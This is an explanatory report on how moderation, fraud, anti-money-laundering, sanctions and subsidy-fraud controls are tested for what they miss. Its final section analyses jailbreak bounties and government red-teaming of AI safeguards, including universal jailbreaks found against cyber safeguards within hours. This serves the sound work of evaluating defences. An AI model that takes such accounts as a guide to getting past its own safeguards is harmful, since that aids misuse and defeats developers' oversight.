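The campaign group Global Witness tests how platforms review ads before publication, which Le Pochat and colleagues couldn't observe. It writes ads that plainly break a platform's rules, submits them, records the decision and withdraws them before anyone else can see them.

In February 2023, Global Witness submitted ten ads containing violent hate speech against LGBTQ+ people in Ireland. YouTube and TikTok approved all ten, and Facebook approved eight (Global Witness, *Irish government must hold Big Tech to account*, 2023). That June, Global Witness and a South African law firm, the Legal Resources Centre, submitted ten xenophobic ads, each in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved every version (Global Witness, 2023). In another South African test, Global Witness submitted 40 ads attacking women journalists. Meta and TikTok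 approved all 40 within 24 hours. YouTube also approved all 40 but restricted the audience for 21, and X stopped only two.

Platforms did better on election disinformation in Europe. Before the 2024 European elections, Global Witness submitted 16 ads aimed at Ireland to TikTok, YouTube and X. TikTok approved all 16, YouTube approved two, and X halted every ad and suspended the account.

RTÉ's *Anti-LGBTQ+ ads approved for publication by leading social media platforms* reported that a Meta spokesperson, responding to the Irish hate speech test, said such ads should not be approved. The companies also suggested that they have several layers of checks, and The Independent's *Concerns raised after social media giants approve anti-LGBT+ adverts* noted that an ad can still be removed after it goes live. This is a fair objection, because withdrawing the ads ends the test before any later check can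 act. However, the later check caught only about one in 20 of the undeclared political ads that reached it from political advertisers.

Ten ads are enough to show that a review is failing. If it approves all ten ads that it should reject, its true approval rate for such ads is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. If it approves 40 out of 40, that lower bound rises to 93%.

Ten ads are too few to rank platforms. Facebook rejected two of the Irish ads and YouTube rejected none, but if two rejections fell at random among those 20 submissions, both would be on the same platform 47% of the time. Small tests are also weak evidence that a review works. By the same calculation as before, a platform that stops 16 out of 16 ads could still be letting through 17% of such ads. X's result may be even weaker evidence, because X could have stopped all 16 ads with a single decision to suspend the account. The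 translated ads in South Africa have a similar problem, since four versions of one ad aren't independent tests.

A result in one country is a poor guide to results in another. In 2022, YouTube rejected every disinformation ad in a US test but approved every one in a simultaneous Brazilian test with very similar ads, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. In 2024, Global Witness found that TikTok and YouTube stopped all its test ads in the UK, but YouTube had approved all the group's test ads in India a few months earlier. Results also go out of date. In a test just before the 2024 US election, TikTok still approved some disinformation ads, but Newsday (2024) reported that the companies, particularly Facebook, had improved since 2022.

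A test that uses only forbidden ads can't reveal false alarms, so a platform that rejected every ad would get a perfect score. Le Pochat and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did test for false alarms, in which Matias and colleagues published 238 ads of their own on each of Facebook and Google to see whether the companies would wrongly block any. Facebook blocked ten and Google blocked none.

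Testers can try far more content when they control who sees it. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the filter that screens chat messages on the live-streaming site Twitch. They opened channels that only they could see and sent over 107,000 messages from four research datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs, it flagged 6.8%.

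The researchers used one bot to post the messages, another to record what appeared in the chat, and a third to read Twitch's notices about what AutoMod had held back. Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor the notices. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that an earlier filter had removed them before they reached AutoMod. The researchers would have credited AutoMod with those catches if they had watched only the chat, or counted them as misses if they had read only the notices.

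Even in a test this large, some of the apparent misses may not have been real ones. The hateful labels came from the datasets, and a message that an annotator called hateful may not break Twitch's rules. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, so the researchers needed 30 developer accounts to finish.

### Test suites and paired cases

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) borrowed a method from software engineering to find out which kinds of hate a filter misses, since a percentage such as 22% doesn't show this. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests, 18 for different kinds of hate and 11 for harmless text that resembles it. The tests contain 3,728 short cases in total. Five annotators labelled each case, and the researchers threw out any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended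 label.

They wrote each harmless case as a close copy of a hateful one. "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants", for instance. A classifier that reacts mainly to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong, whichever way it leans. The table shows some results from December 2020 for Perspective API, a free moderation tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw:

| Type of case | Correct label | Perspective was right |
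|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 54.0% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% |
| "No Muslim deserves to die" and similar | Harmless | 3.8% |

Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful cases, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, caught only 9% of the hateful cases and did not flag 86.6% of the harmless ones.

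Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, and it may have others that nobody wrote a test for. The overall percentages also depend on how many cases each test contains, so 89.5% is not an estimate of recall on real posts. Test suites also need to be adapted for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

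*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger audit of five commercial moderation services, run between March and August 2024. It used about five million queries from four datasets. Two of the datasets show how much the miss rate depends on the test material. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit hate, and ToxiGen contains implicit hate that is partly machine-written.

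| Service | Explicit: missed | Explicit: false alarms | Implicit: missed | Implicit: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Google had the lowest miss rate for explicit hate, but it achieved this by also flagging most of the harmless comments. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% is doubtful, because the paper also gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% on that dataset. Half of the dataset is harmless, so that accuracy would imply a miss rate of about 54%.

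Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate, but it gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time. Many of its misses therefore probably came from a threshold that was too high for this material. Customers of these services usually choose their own threshold, so the miss rate an outside tester measures depends partly on the threshold they chose.

The audit also shows that a classifier can do worse on other datasets than in its developer's own tests. Jigsaw reported that Perspective ranked hateful text above harmless text 97% to 99% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues also got 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but they got between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets.

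Some of the apparent misses were errors in the datasets. When the researchers reread a sample of each service's misses, they judged 7% to 12% not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%.

Paired cases avoid much of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that name a group and changed only the name, for example from a minority to the corresponding majority. Nobody has to decide whether the sentence is hateful, because a neutral change of name shouldn't alter the score either way. They compared about 35,000 pairs. Naming gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This explains part of the pattern in the table, because a service that relies on group names will flag harmless sentences that contain them and miss hateful ones that don't. The method needs equivalent pairs, which are hard to guarantee outside short, simple sentences.

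The exact figures for Perspective are now out of date. Jigsaw has retrained the model several times without publishing a list of changes, and it is closing the service at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how one retraining affected a standard collection of prompts. When other researchers scored the collection again, about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Any audit of a live classifier can become outdated like this, and an outsider may not find out unless they run the same cases again.

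### Prevalence figures and who checks them

Test suites measure how a classifier handles chosen cases, but platforms also publish figures about their real traffic. The most useful is prevalence, the share of views that go to forbidden content. Meta estimates it from a sample of views, so posts that more people saw count for more. Because the sample contains only what people saw, prevalence measures what moderation missed. A low figure may mean that the classifiers are good or that few people posted anything forbidden. Distinguishing the two also requires knowing how much the platform removed.

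Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess the figures in its enforcement report. Such an assessment checks whether a company followed its stated method, but doesn't measure the result again. Suppose a platform's reviewers label 10,000 random views and find five violations. An assessor can confirm that the sample was random, that the records show five violations and that the published prevalence of 0.05% follows from them. If the reviewers overlooked another 15 violations, the true figure in the sample is 0.2%, but the assessor wouldn't discover this without labeling the views again.

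Outsiders have measured the results of moderation directly on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's own definition of hate speech. About 0.29% were hateful, and 20.4% of those were gone five months later.

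That is an upper limit on what Twitter's hate speech enforcement achieved for these tweets, because people also delete their own tweets and Twitter suspends accounts for other reasons. The researchers therefore compared hateful tweets with harmless ones. Hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear, depending on the other factors in the calculation. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear, so the method can detect enforcement. Twitter's last transparency report before the sale had listed hate speech among the categories it acted on most, which is compatible with these findings because a large number of removals can still be a tiny share of all hateful posts.

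In the sample, the hateful tweets that got the most engagement were, if anything, the least likely to be removed. If so, a miss rate based on tweets rather than views would understate how much of the hate that people saw had been missed.

This audit has limits too. It covers a single day, and the researchers collected each tweet ten minutes after it appeared, so they couldn't see anything Twitter had blocked before then. They also couldn't directly tell whether Twitter was showing some tweets to fewer people instead of removing them. The annotators often disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech.

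Tonneau and colleagues ran newer classifiers, including GPT-5.1, on the same tweets. None could catch most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text. The older classifiers in the test did rank hate well, with half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Sampling by score would therefore find many of Twitter's misses efficiently, but the other half of the hateful tweets were spread through the remaining 96.8%. The random sample contained about 1,500 hateful tweets, enough to measure misses without sorting by score.

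### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Twitter audit depended on data access that the company offered at the time and could withdraw. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives outsiders some access by law. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and Article 40 opens some of their data to researchers.

The yearly audit checks whether a platform has met its obligations under the Act, including the obligation to publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is and how often it errs. An auditor can find that a platform has met this obligation if the figures exist and the platform calculated them as it described. If the platform reports plain accuracy, the figure will be high even for a classifier that misses almost everything. A favourable opinion on this obligation is therefore weak evidence of high recall, unless the auditors also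 drew and labelled their own sample of posts that the classifier passed.

Article 40(4) comes closer to letting outsiders measure the result. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it gives vetted researchers the right to obtain data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A research team could use it to request a random sample of posts and the platform's decisions on them, including posts the platform removed before anyone saw them. Such a sample would fill the gap in both the Facebook and Twitter audits.

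The right applies to the platform, but not to every company that supplies its classifiers. When Hartmann and colleagues wrote in 2025, the Act required Google to provide data but did not require Jigsaw to, even though Google's parent company owns it. Major news sites used Jigsaw's Perspective classifier to moderate their comments, but researchers who wanted to know what it missed could only send it text and read the scores.

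## How are fraud and sanctions controls tested for misses?

A missed card fraud costs someone money, unlike most hateful posts that stay up, and the cardholder usually complains. Payment companies therefore hear about many of their misses without having to look. They know less about the payments they block, because they can't see whether a payment that never happened would have been fraudulent. People who launder money or evade sanctions don't report it, so banks and government agencies have to look for those misses.

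### How the truth about a card payment arrives

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on the one its industrial partner uses. Simple rules block clearly fraudulent payments. The system authorises the rest, and a classifier then scores them. Investigators phone the owners of the cards with the riskiest payments, ask which recent payments were fraudulent and record the answers as labels. The researchers assumed that investigators could check up to 100 cards a day, while their data averaged more than 160,000 payments a day.

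The remaining payments stay unlabelled until the cardholder disputes them. If the cardholder doesn't dispute a payment within, say, a month, the company records it as genuine. So when both the classifier and the cardholder miss a fraud, the company trains its next classifier on it as a genuine payment. About 0.2% of the payments in the study were recorded as fraudulent, but that figure excludes frauds that nobody noticed.

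Disputes take time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one real system had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block the large majority. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. In the meantime, they can estimate the model's performance from its own confidence scores, but this estimate is typically too favourable once the pattern of fraud has changed.

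Dal Pozzolo and colleagues illustrate the effect of the delay with an example. Investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, so they know the same day that 40% of their checks found fraud. If 50 cards had fraud on them that day, the system found 80% of those cards. But the company can't calculate this figure until the disputes come in, because only then does it know about the other ten.

Waiting for labels solves only part of the problem. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are only late from labels whose arrival depends on the system's own decisions. The company eventually gets the right estimate if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and whether the payment was fraudulent. Otherwise, the estimate has verification bias, which is also a problem in medical research.

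Investigators' labels are biased because they come only from cards the classifier already suspected. Random checks on low-scoring payments would help, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests for them, since each check takes time from a riskier payment.

### Letting some suspicious payments through

Blocked payments never get labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. The payments company Stripe warns merchants in its documentation that they have "no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. The missing labels also make it harder to train new models. If Stripe trained them only on payments it had let through, they would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect it, according to the summary of a Stripe talk at a PyData conference.

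Stripe's Michael Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, describes a way around this. Normally the system would block every payment that scores above 50. Instead, it lets a random 5% of them through and waits about 60 days to learn which were fraudulent. Each fraud in this group represents 20, so if there are 4,000, the classifier gave a blocking score to about 80,000. Suppose another 10,000 frauds scored 50 or lower and passed in the ordinary way:

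recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

The choice has to be random, or multiplying by 20 would give the wrong total. Manapat adds that the randomness provides unbiased data for training new models.

In this example, the company lets through 4,000 frauds that it had already spotted. It can reduce that number by letting through a smaller share of the highest-scoring payments, as long as it records the probability of letting each one through and weights the results to match. A payment company can accept these losses because it can refund a stolen purchase.

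Random pass-through corrects only the number of catches. The figure of 10,000 misses still comes from disputes, so it leaves out any fraud that nobody reports.

### Below-the-line testing of money-laundering monitors

Banks look for money laundering with monitors that flag transactions for staff to investigate. Many use simple rules, such as an alert for every transfer of $10,000 or more. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* lists below-the-line testing as one of two methods for deciding whether to change a threshold. The bank picks a band just under the threshold, and reviewers examine a sample of the transactions in that band as if each had set off an alert.

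Protiviti's *Tuning suspicious transaction monitoring scenarios* describes how this works. The bank changes the threshold in a test environment and generates the alerts it would have received. Reviewers then compare those alerts with known warning signs and with the suspicious activity reports the bank has sent to the authorities. According to Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, the threshold is too high if reviewers keep finding suspicious cases.

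Take an invented month with 100,000 transfers:

| Size of transfer | Transfers | Reviewed | Suspicious | Estimated total suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| $8,000 to $9,999 | 2,000 | 200 | 6 | 60 |
| Under $8,000 | 97,000 | 0 | – | Unknown |

The six suspicious transfers in the sample suggest that the band contains about 60, more than the rule caught. If the bank lowers the threshold to $8,000, it should catch about 110 a month instead of 50, but its staff will have to review 3,000 alerts instead of 1,000. The bank can then test the next band down. Even if all 200 transfers had looked innocent, the band could still have contained up to about 30 suspicious ones, by the rule of three.

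If one in 1,000 of the smaller transfers in the bottom row is suspicious, the bank is missing another 97. Its recall at the original threshold is then 50 / 207, or 24%, rather than the 45% that the top two rows suggest. Sardine overstates the reach of below-the-line testing when it calls it the only test that addresses what a monitoring programme misses, because the test covers one narrow band under one rule and excludes launderers who keep their transfers well below $8,000.

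Reviewers in this test judge whether a transfer looks suspicious, but they don't know for certain whether the money came from crime. The bank also runs the test on itself and has an interest in the result, since a lower threshold means more alerts and more staff. Regulators know this, so examiners test transactions on both sides of the threshold, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), and regulators have acted against institutions that let staffing levels drive the results. Regulators give less direction on false alarms and have issued no guidance on an acceptable rate, according to Abrigo's *Optimizing your AML program with above the line below the line testing*.

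A New York State rule called Part 504, which took effect on 1 January 2017, requires the institutions the state regulates to test their whole monitoring programme before and after they put it into use, and to certify their compliance every year (Arnold & Porter, *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation*, 2017). They must also document their thresholds and keep analysing whether these are still relevant (Recor, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, 2021). Below-the-line testing is a common way to do that analysis. According to Crisil, the rule doesn't cover national banks, among others.

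### Planted names in sanctions screening

Sanctions screening has clearer right answers, because governments publish the names that firms must catch. Screening software scores how similar each customer's name is to the names on the list, so a slightly different spelling can still set off an alert.

A firm can't tell from everyday results whether its screening software misses sanctioned clients. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, found that 95% of the firms with automated or repeated screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022. Such a firm may have no sanctioned clients, or its software may have missed some.

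For example, Starling Bank's misconfigured tool didn't check customers against the whole sanctions list, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*. In September 2024, the FCA fined the bank almost £29 million, partly for that failure.

Real matches are scarce, so the FCA tests firms' screening systems with synthetic data. UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology will impact* reports that the FCA said in July 2022 it had begun using a tool for this, and that firms load the data into their systems themselves. A&O Shearman's *Future approach to enforcement* notes that the data came from the government's sanctions office. Some test records carry a sanctioned name exactly as listed, and others carry a slightly altered version. The FCA knows which records should set off an alert, so it can count how many do.

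Between 2022 and 2023, the FCA assessed more than 90 firms using this tool and other information, according to Ashurst's *Thought for the Week*. Steptoe's *FCA publishes findings of its assessment of UK financial services firms* reports that some systems were so sensitive that false alarms strained the staff reviewing them, others missed sanctioned people, and some couldn't raise an alert for certain names on the official list.

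In the FCA's later testing, reported in May 2026, "90% of alerts raised during testing correctly identified the relevant sanctioned party" when the names were exact. For altered names, the figure was 75%. Read literally, these percentages measure precision (the share of alerts that were correct), not recall (the share of sanctioned names caught). If the FCA submitted 1,000 sanctioned names and a system raised 800 alerts, 720 of them correct, then 90% of its alerts would be correct, but it would have caught only 72% of the names. The FCA may have meant recall, since it presents the 90% as evidence that firms were generally effective at identifying sanctioned parties. It doesn't give the number of names submitted, which would settle the question.

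The report gives more detail on why systems missed names. Some firms had left titles in the name field, and the extra words pushed the similarity score below the threshold. Other systems skipped one-word names and names containing digits by default. Some very long names exceeded a character limit and failed without an alert. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why a name had failed. These are all ordinary misses, and a firm could fix them without making its system more sensitive to every other customer.

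Firms load the test data, so they know about the test. The FCA says results improved during the programme for both exact and altered names. The systems may well have got better, but the FCA had also published its concerns in 2023, so firms tested later had a better idea of what to prepare for.

A good test result also leaves much of the process in which a breach can occur untested. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a failed data feed kept a set of transactions from reaching the screening system for an extended period. Routine monitoring didn't detect the failure, and a test file loaded directly into the screening software wouldn't have either. At another bank, the software raised alerts on a sanctioned person, but staff released transactions before anyone had restricted the account.

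Planted names also can't measure how well a firm finds companies that sanctioned people secretly own, because those companies' names may not be on any list. One wholesale bank let through a payment for controlled goods on their way to Russia because a logistics firm in a third country hid the destination. The bank discovered the miss later, when a similar payment set off a different monitor and staff reviewed the customer's history.

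The FCA has since extended planted data from names to behaviour. Its *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes an artificial dataset with hidden money-laundering patterns, which firms can use to test new detection tools. The dataset provides the known answers that below-the-line testing lacks, but only for patterns its designers thought to include. TLT's *FCA synthetic data and anti money laundering project report* stresses that firms still have to test their systems in real use.

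### Covert tests with fictitious applicants

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and runs some of its tests covertly. In the most recent round, it applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports the preliminary results.

The subsidy lowers the monthly premium for people who buy insurance through an official marketplace, and the government pays it directly to the insurer. GAO created 20 fictitious people and, in October 2024, applied on behalf of four of them for coverage through the end of that year. It used Social Security numbers that the government had never issued and stated incomes low enough to qualify. It submitted two applications through HealthCare.gov and two by phone through insurance brokers. GAO's staff behaved as ordinary customers would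 and, when a test required it, sent counterfeit documents they had made with publicly available materials.

The marketplace approved all four, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. Because GAO had planned each application and kept a record of every step, it could also see where the checks had broken down:

- Both website applicants failed the online identity check, as GAO expected, since they had no credit history. The marketplace cleared them after GAO sent fictitious identification.
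- The brokers' systems flagged both applicants' social security numbers as unverified. The brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications anyway.
- The marketplace told one applicant that it had verified their income from documents they had submitted. GAO hadn't submitted any.

In all four cases, an automated check correctly identified a problem, but the application was later approved. A count of approvals alone would not have shown this.

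GAO then applied for 2025 cover for all 20 people, including the original four. The marketplace initially approved 19. GAO dropped the other application because its broker stopped replying, not because a check blocked it. The marketplace later cancelled one person's cover because GAO had not sent the citizenship documents it requested. The remaining 18 still had subsidised insurance in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. The marketplace therefore missed 18 of the 19 applications that GAO pursued, a slightly higher rate than the usual summary of 18 out of 20 suggests.

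GAO knew the right answer in every case because it had invented the applicants. The marketplace and the brokers didn't know which applications were fake, so they couldn't prepare for them as firms can for the FCA's test. But they had reason to know such tests happen, since GAO had published similar results for 2014 to 2016.

GAO chose the scenarios for its 19 fake applications itself, and real fraudsters may use very different ones. If the 19 had been a random sample of all fake applications, the results would imply, at 95% confidence, that the marketplace fails to stop at least 77% of them. GAO also warns that its results don't apply to enrolment as a whole. They show that fake applicants can get through, but not how many do. Seto Bagdoyan, the GAO director who presented the findings to Congress (Bagdoyan, 2025), told InsuranceNewsNet in *Obamacare enrollment fraud* that the work focused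 on "indicators of potential fraud" and didn't quantify it.

GAO also searched the marketplace's records to get closer to a count. It found that about 0.42% of the social security numbers with subsidised cover in 2023, or over 58,000, matched government death records. One number had been used on more than 125 policies, for a total of over 71 years of insurance in a single year. These findings are only leads, because death records contain errors and some people mistype their numbers. A July 2026 GAO report on insurance brokers still described findings from the December report as preliminary.

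Estimates of the total are contested. CBS News' *RFK Jr., Oz claim fraud crackdown drove ACA enrollment drop* (2026) reports that the Trump administration attributed a large fall in enrolment almost entirely to its fraud crackdown, while analysts pointed to rising premiums. GAO's covert test can't settle that dispute because all its applications were fake.

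## What do attempts to evade an AI safeguard show about its strength?

To measure how well a gate resists evasion, companies ask people to attack it, which is called red-teaming. The attackers may be security firms, government researchers, or members of the public competing for a bug bounty prize. Red-teamers know which requests the gate should stop, just as the GAO investigators did with their fictitious applicants. But GAO planned its applications in advance, while red-teamers change their approach after each failure until something works or they give up.

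### Four ways to score the same attack

Imagine a tester with ten harmful goals, each a question that the gate should block. The tester makes 1,000 attempts over 40 hours, and the first 950 fail. In the 38th hour the tester finds a jailbreak that works on eight of the ten goals, and 40 of the remaining 50 attempts succeed. There are four common ways to score this:

- Success per attempt is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.
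- Success per goal is eight out of ten, or 80%.
- Breadth, the number of goals that a single jailbreak unlocks, is also eight out of ten. It would be lower if the tester had needed a different jailbreak for each goal.
- The time to the first universal jailbreak is 38 hours, if "universal" means that it works on most of the goals.

The success rate per attempt depends heavily on when the tester stops. Another 1,000 attempts with the same jailbreak would raise it from 4% to 42%, even though the gate would be just as strong. A jailbreak's breadth matters most where the harm takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort rises rapidly for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one.

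None of these scores is a miss rate for real traffic, which also depends on how many harmful requests involve evasion at all:

live miss rate = (1 − *e*) × *m*₀ + *e* × *m*₁

Here *e* is the share of harmful exchanges in which someone is trying to evade the gate, *m*₁ is the miss rate for those exchanges, and *m*₀ is the miss rate for the rest. Suppose *m*₀ is 10% and *m*₁ is 80%. If 1% of harmful exchanges involve evasion, the live miss rate is 10.7%. If half do, it is 45%. Red-teaming provides evidence about *m*₁ when the evaders have the testers' skills and tools, but none about *e* or *m*₀. *e* can rise suddenly if someone publishes a working jailbreak.

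Similarly, recall on a developer's own set of hard cases may be quite different from recall on ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in its evaluation set. OpenAI picked these cases to be challenging, and they include borderline examples from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples.

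### Tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated, including many of the most effective known attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. This is a fair comparison of the two set-ups, but a per-attempt rate is a poor guide to whether someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, a person who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that stops one version of an attack will often stop the next too.

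Anthropic also ran a two-month bug bounty in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of this approach. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. The company counts 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, but this includes only people who passed at least one question. Counting everyone who tried, there were 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours. The rate of universal jailbreaks can therefore reasonably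 be given as one per 3,700 hours or one per 10,000 hours, depending on whose time is counted.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further bounties on four designs. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five target questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered every question |
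|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate, at about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they tested, but the counts are small. If the final system were only as strong as the original pair, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of one or none. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system, that chance would have been 48%. The bounty is reasonable evidence that the final system improves on the original design, but it can't show whether it is stronger than the two-stage system.

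The zeros in the last column also apply only to bounty participants. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What "none found" rules out

The rule of three applies to testing hours as well as samples. Assuming testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one implies, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most 3 per 1,000 hours. A public bounty before Fable 5's launch reached roughly 1,000 hours of testing.

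According to Anthropic's system card, participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but the probe was a version trained on Opus 4.8's activations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported the bounty as a test of Fable 5's own safeguards, and said that more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. The hours are an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026. Participants had to get the model to complete realistic offensive tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus models could usually complete, so a failure was more likely to come from the safeguards than from a lack of ability. Participants completed two of the simpler, more dual-use tasks, with jailbreaks that worked only on those tasks.

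A separate private bounty did use Fable 5, and received 2,000 submissions but no successful jailbreak. If those submissions took as long as attempts in the public bounty, they amount to about 20 hours of work. Finding no jailbreak in that time rules out only a rate higher than about one every seven hours. Anthropic lists the small number of attempts on Fable 5 as a reason for caution. It adds that participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and that they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

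Even the larger bound applies only to testers with the same skill and tools. It also assumes a constant rate, and people attacking a safeguard usually learn as they go. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests, the four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. Participants in the 2025 public challenge averaged about 11 hours each. If most people need 30 hours to understand a safeguard well enough to break it, 100 people working ten hours each may find nothing, while ten people working 100 hours each may all succeed, even though both groups would report 1,000 hours.

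If 1,000 people worked simultaneously, each at a rate of one jailbreak every 333 hours, the first jailbreak would take 20 minutes on average, so that rate doesn't mean the public is safe for 333 hours.

### Expert testers with more access

Government red-teamers have found jailbreaks much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools.

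AISI and OpenAI worked on GPT-5.6 in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI changing the system, and AISI trying again. OpenAI says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or the hours spent on each.

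In those rounds, AISI could read the exact policy, the reasoning of the model that judged each exchange, and the classifier's verdicts in real time. A criminal would have none of this and would probably need longer. But a determined criminal group might keep going for months, while AISI's staff eventually had to move on to other work.

AISI also tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic, AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long one. At the bounty's rate of one jailbreak every 333 hours, the chance of finding one in six hours would be less than 2%. The two results are compatible because AISI's team had different skills and methods, and its first success was on single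 questions, while bounty participants had to complete whole tasks.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Attackers got past them on single questions much sooner, but had not gotten a complete long task past them when the system card came out.

In its statement on Fable 5, AISI warns against ranking companies by these times. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so it says that the time and effort do not measure the safeguards' relative robustness and are not comparable with its tests of other safeguards.

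Private testers had mixed results too. SC Media reports that the security firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get ransomware from Opus 4.8 running behind Fable 5's safeguards, but failed. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 itself and got no help with single cyberattack questions, while other partners found a handful of successful jailbreaks. Publicly known techniques are a useful minimum test, but developers can train against them, so blocking all 30 is weak evidence that the safeguards would block new ones.

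### Automated attacks on thousands of goals

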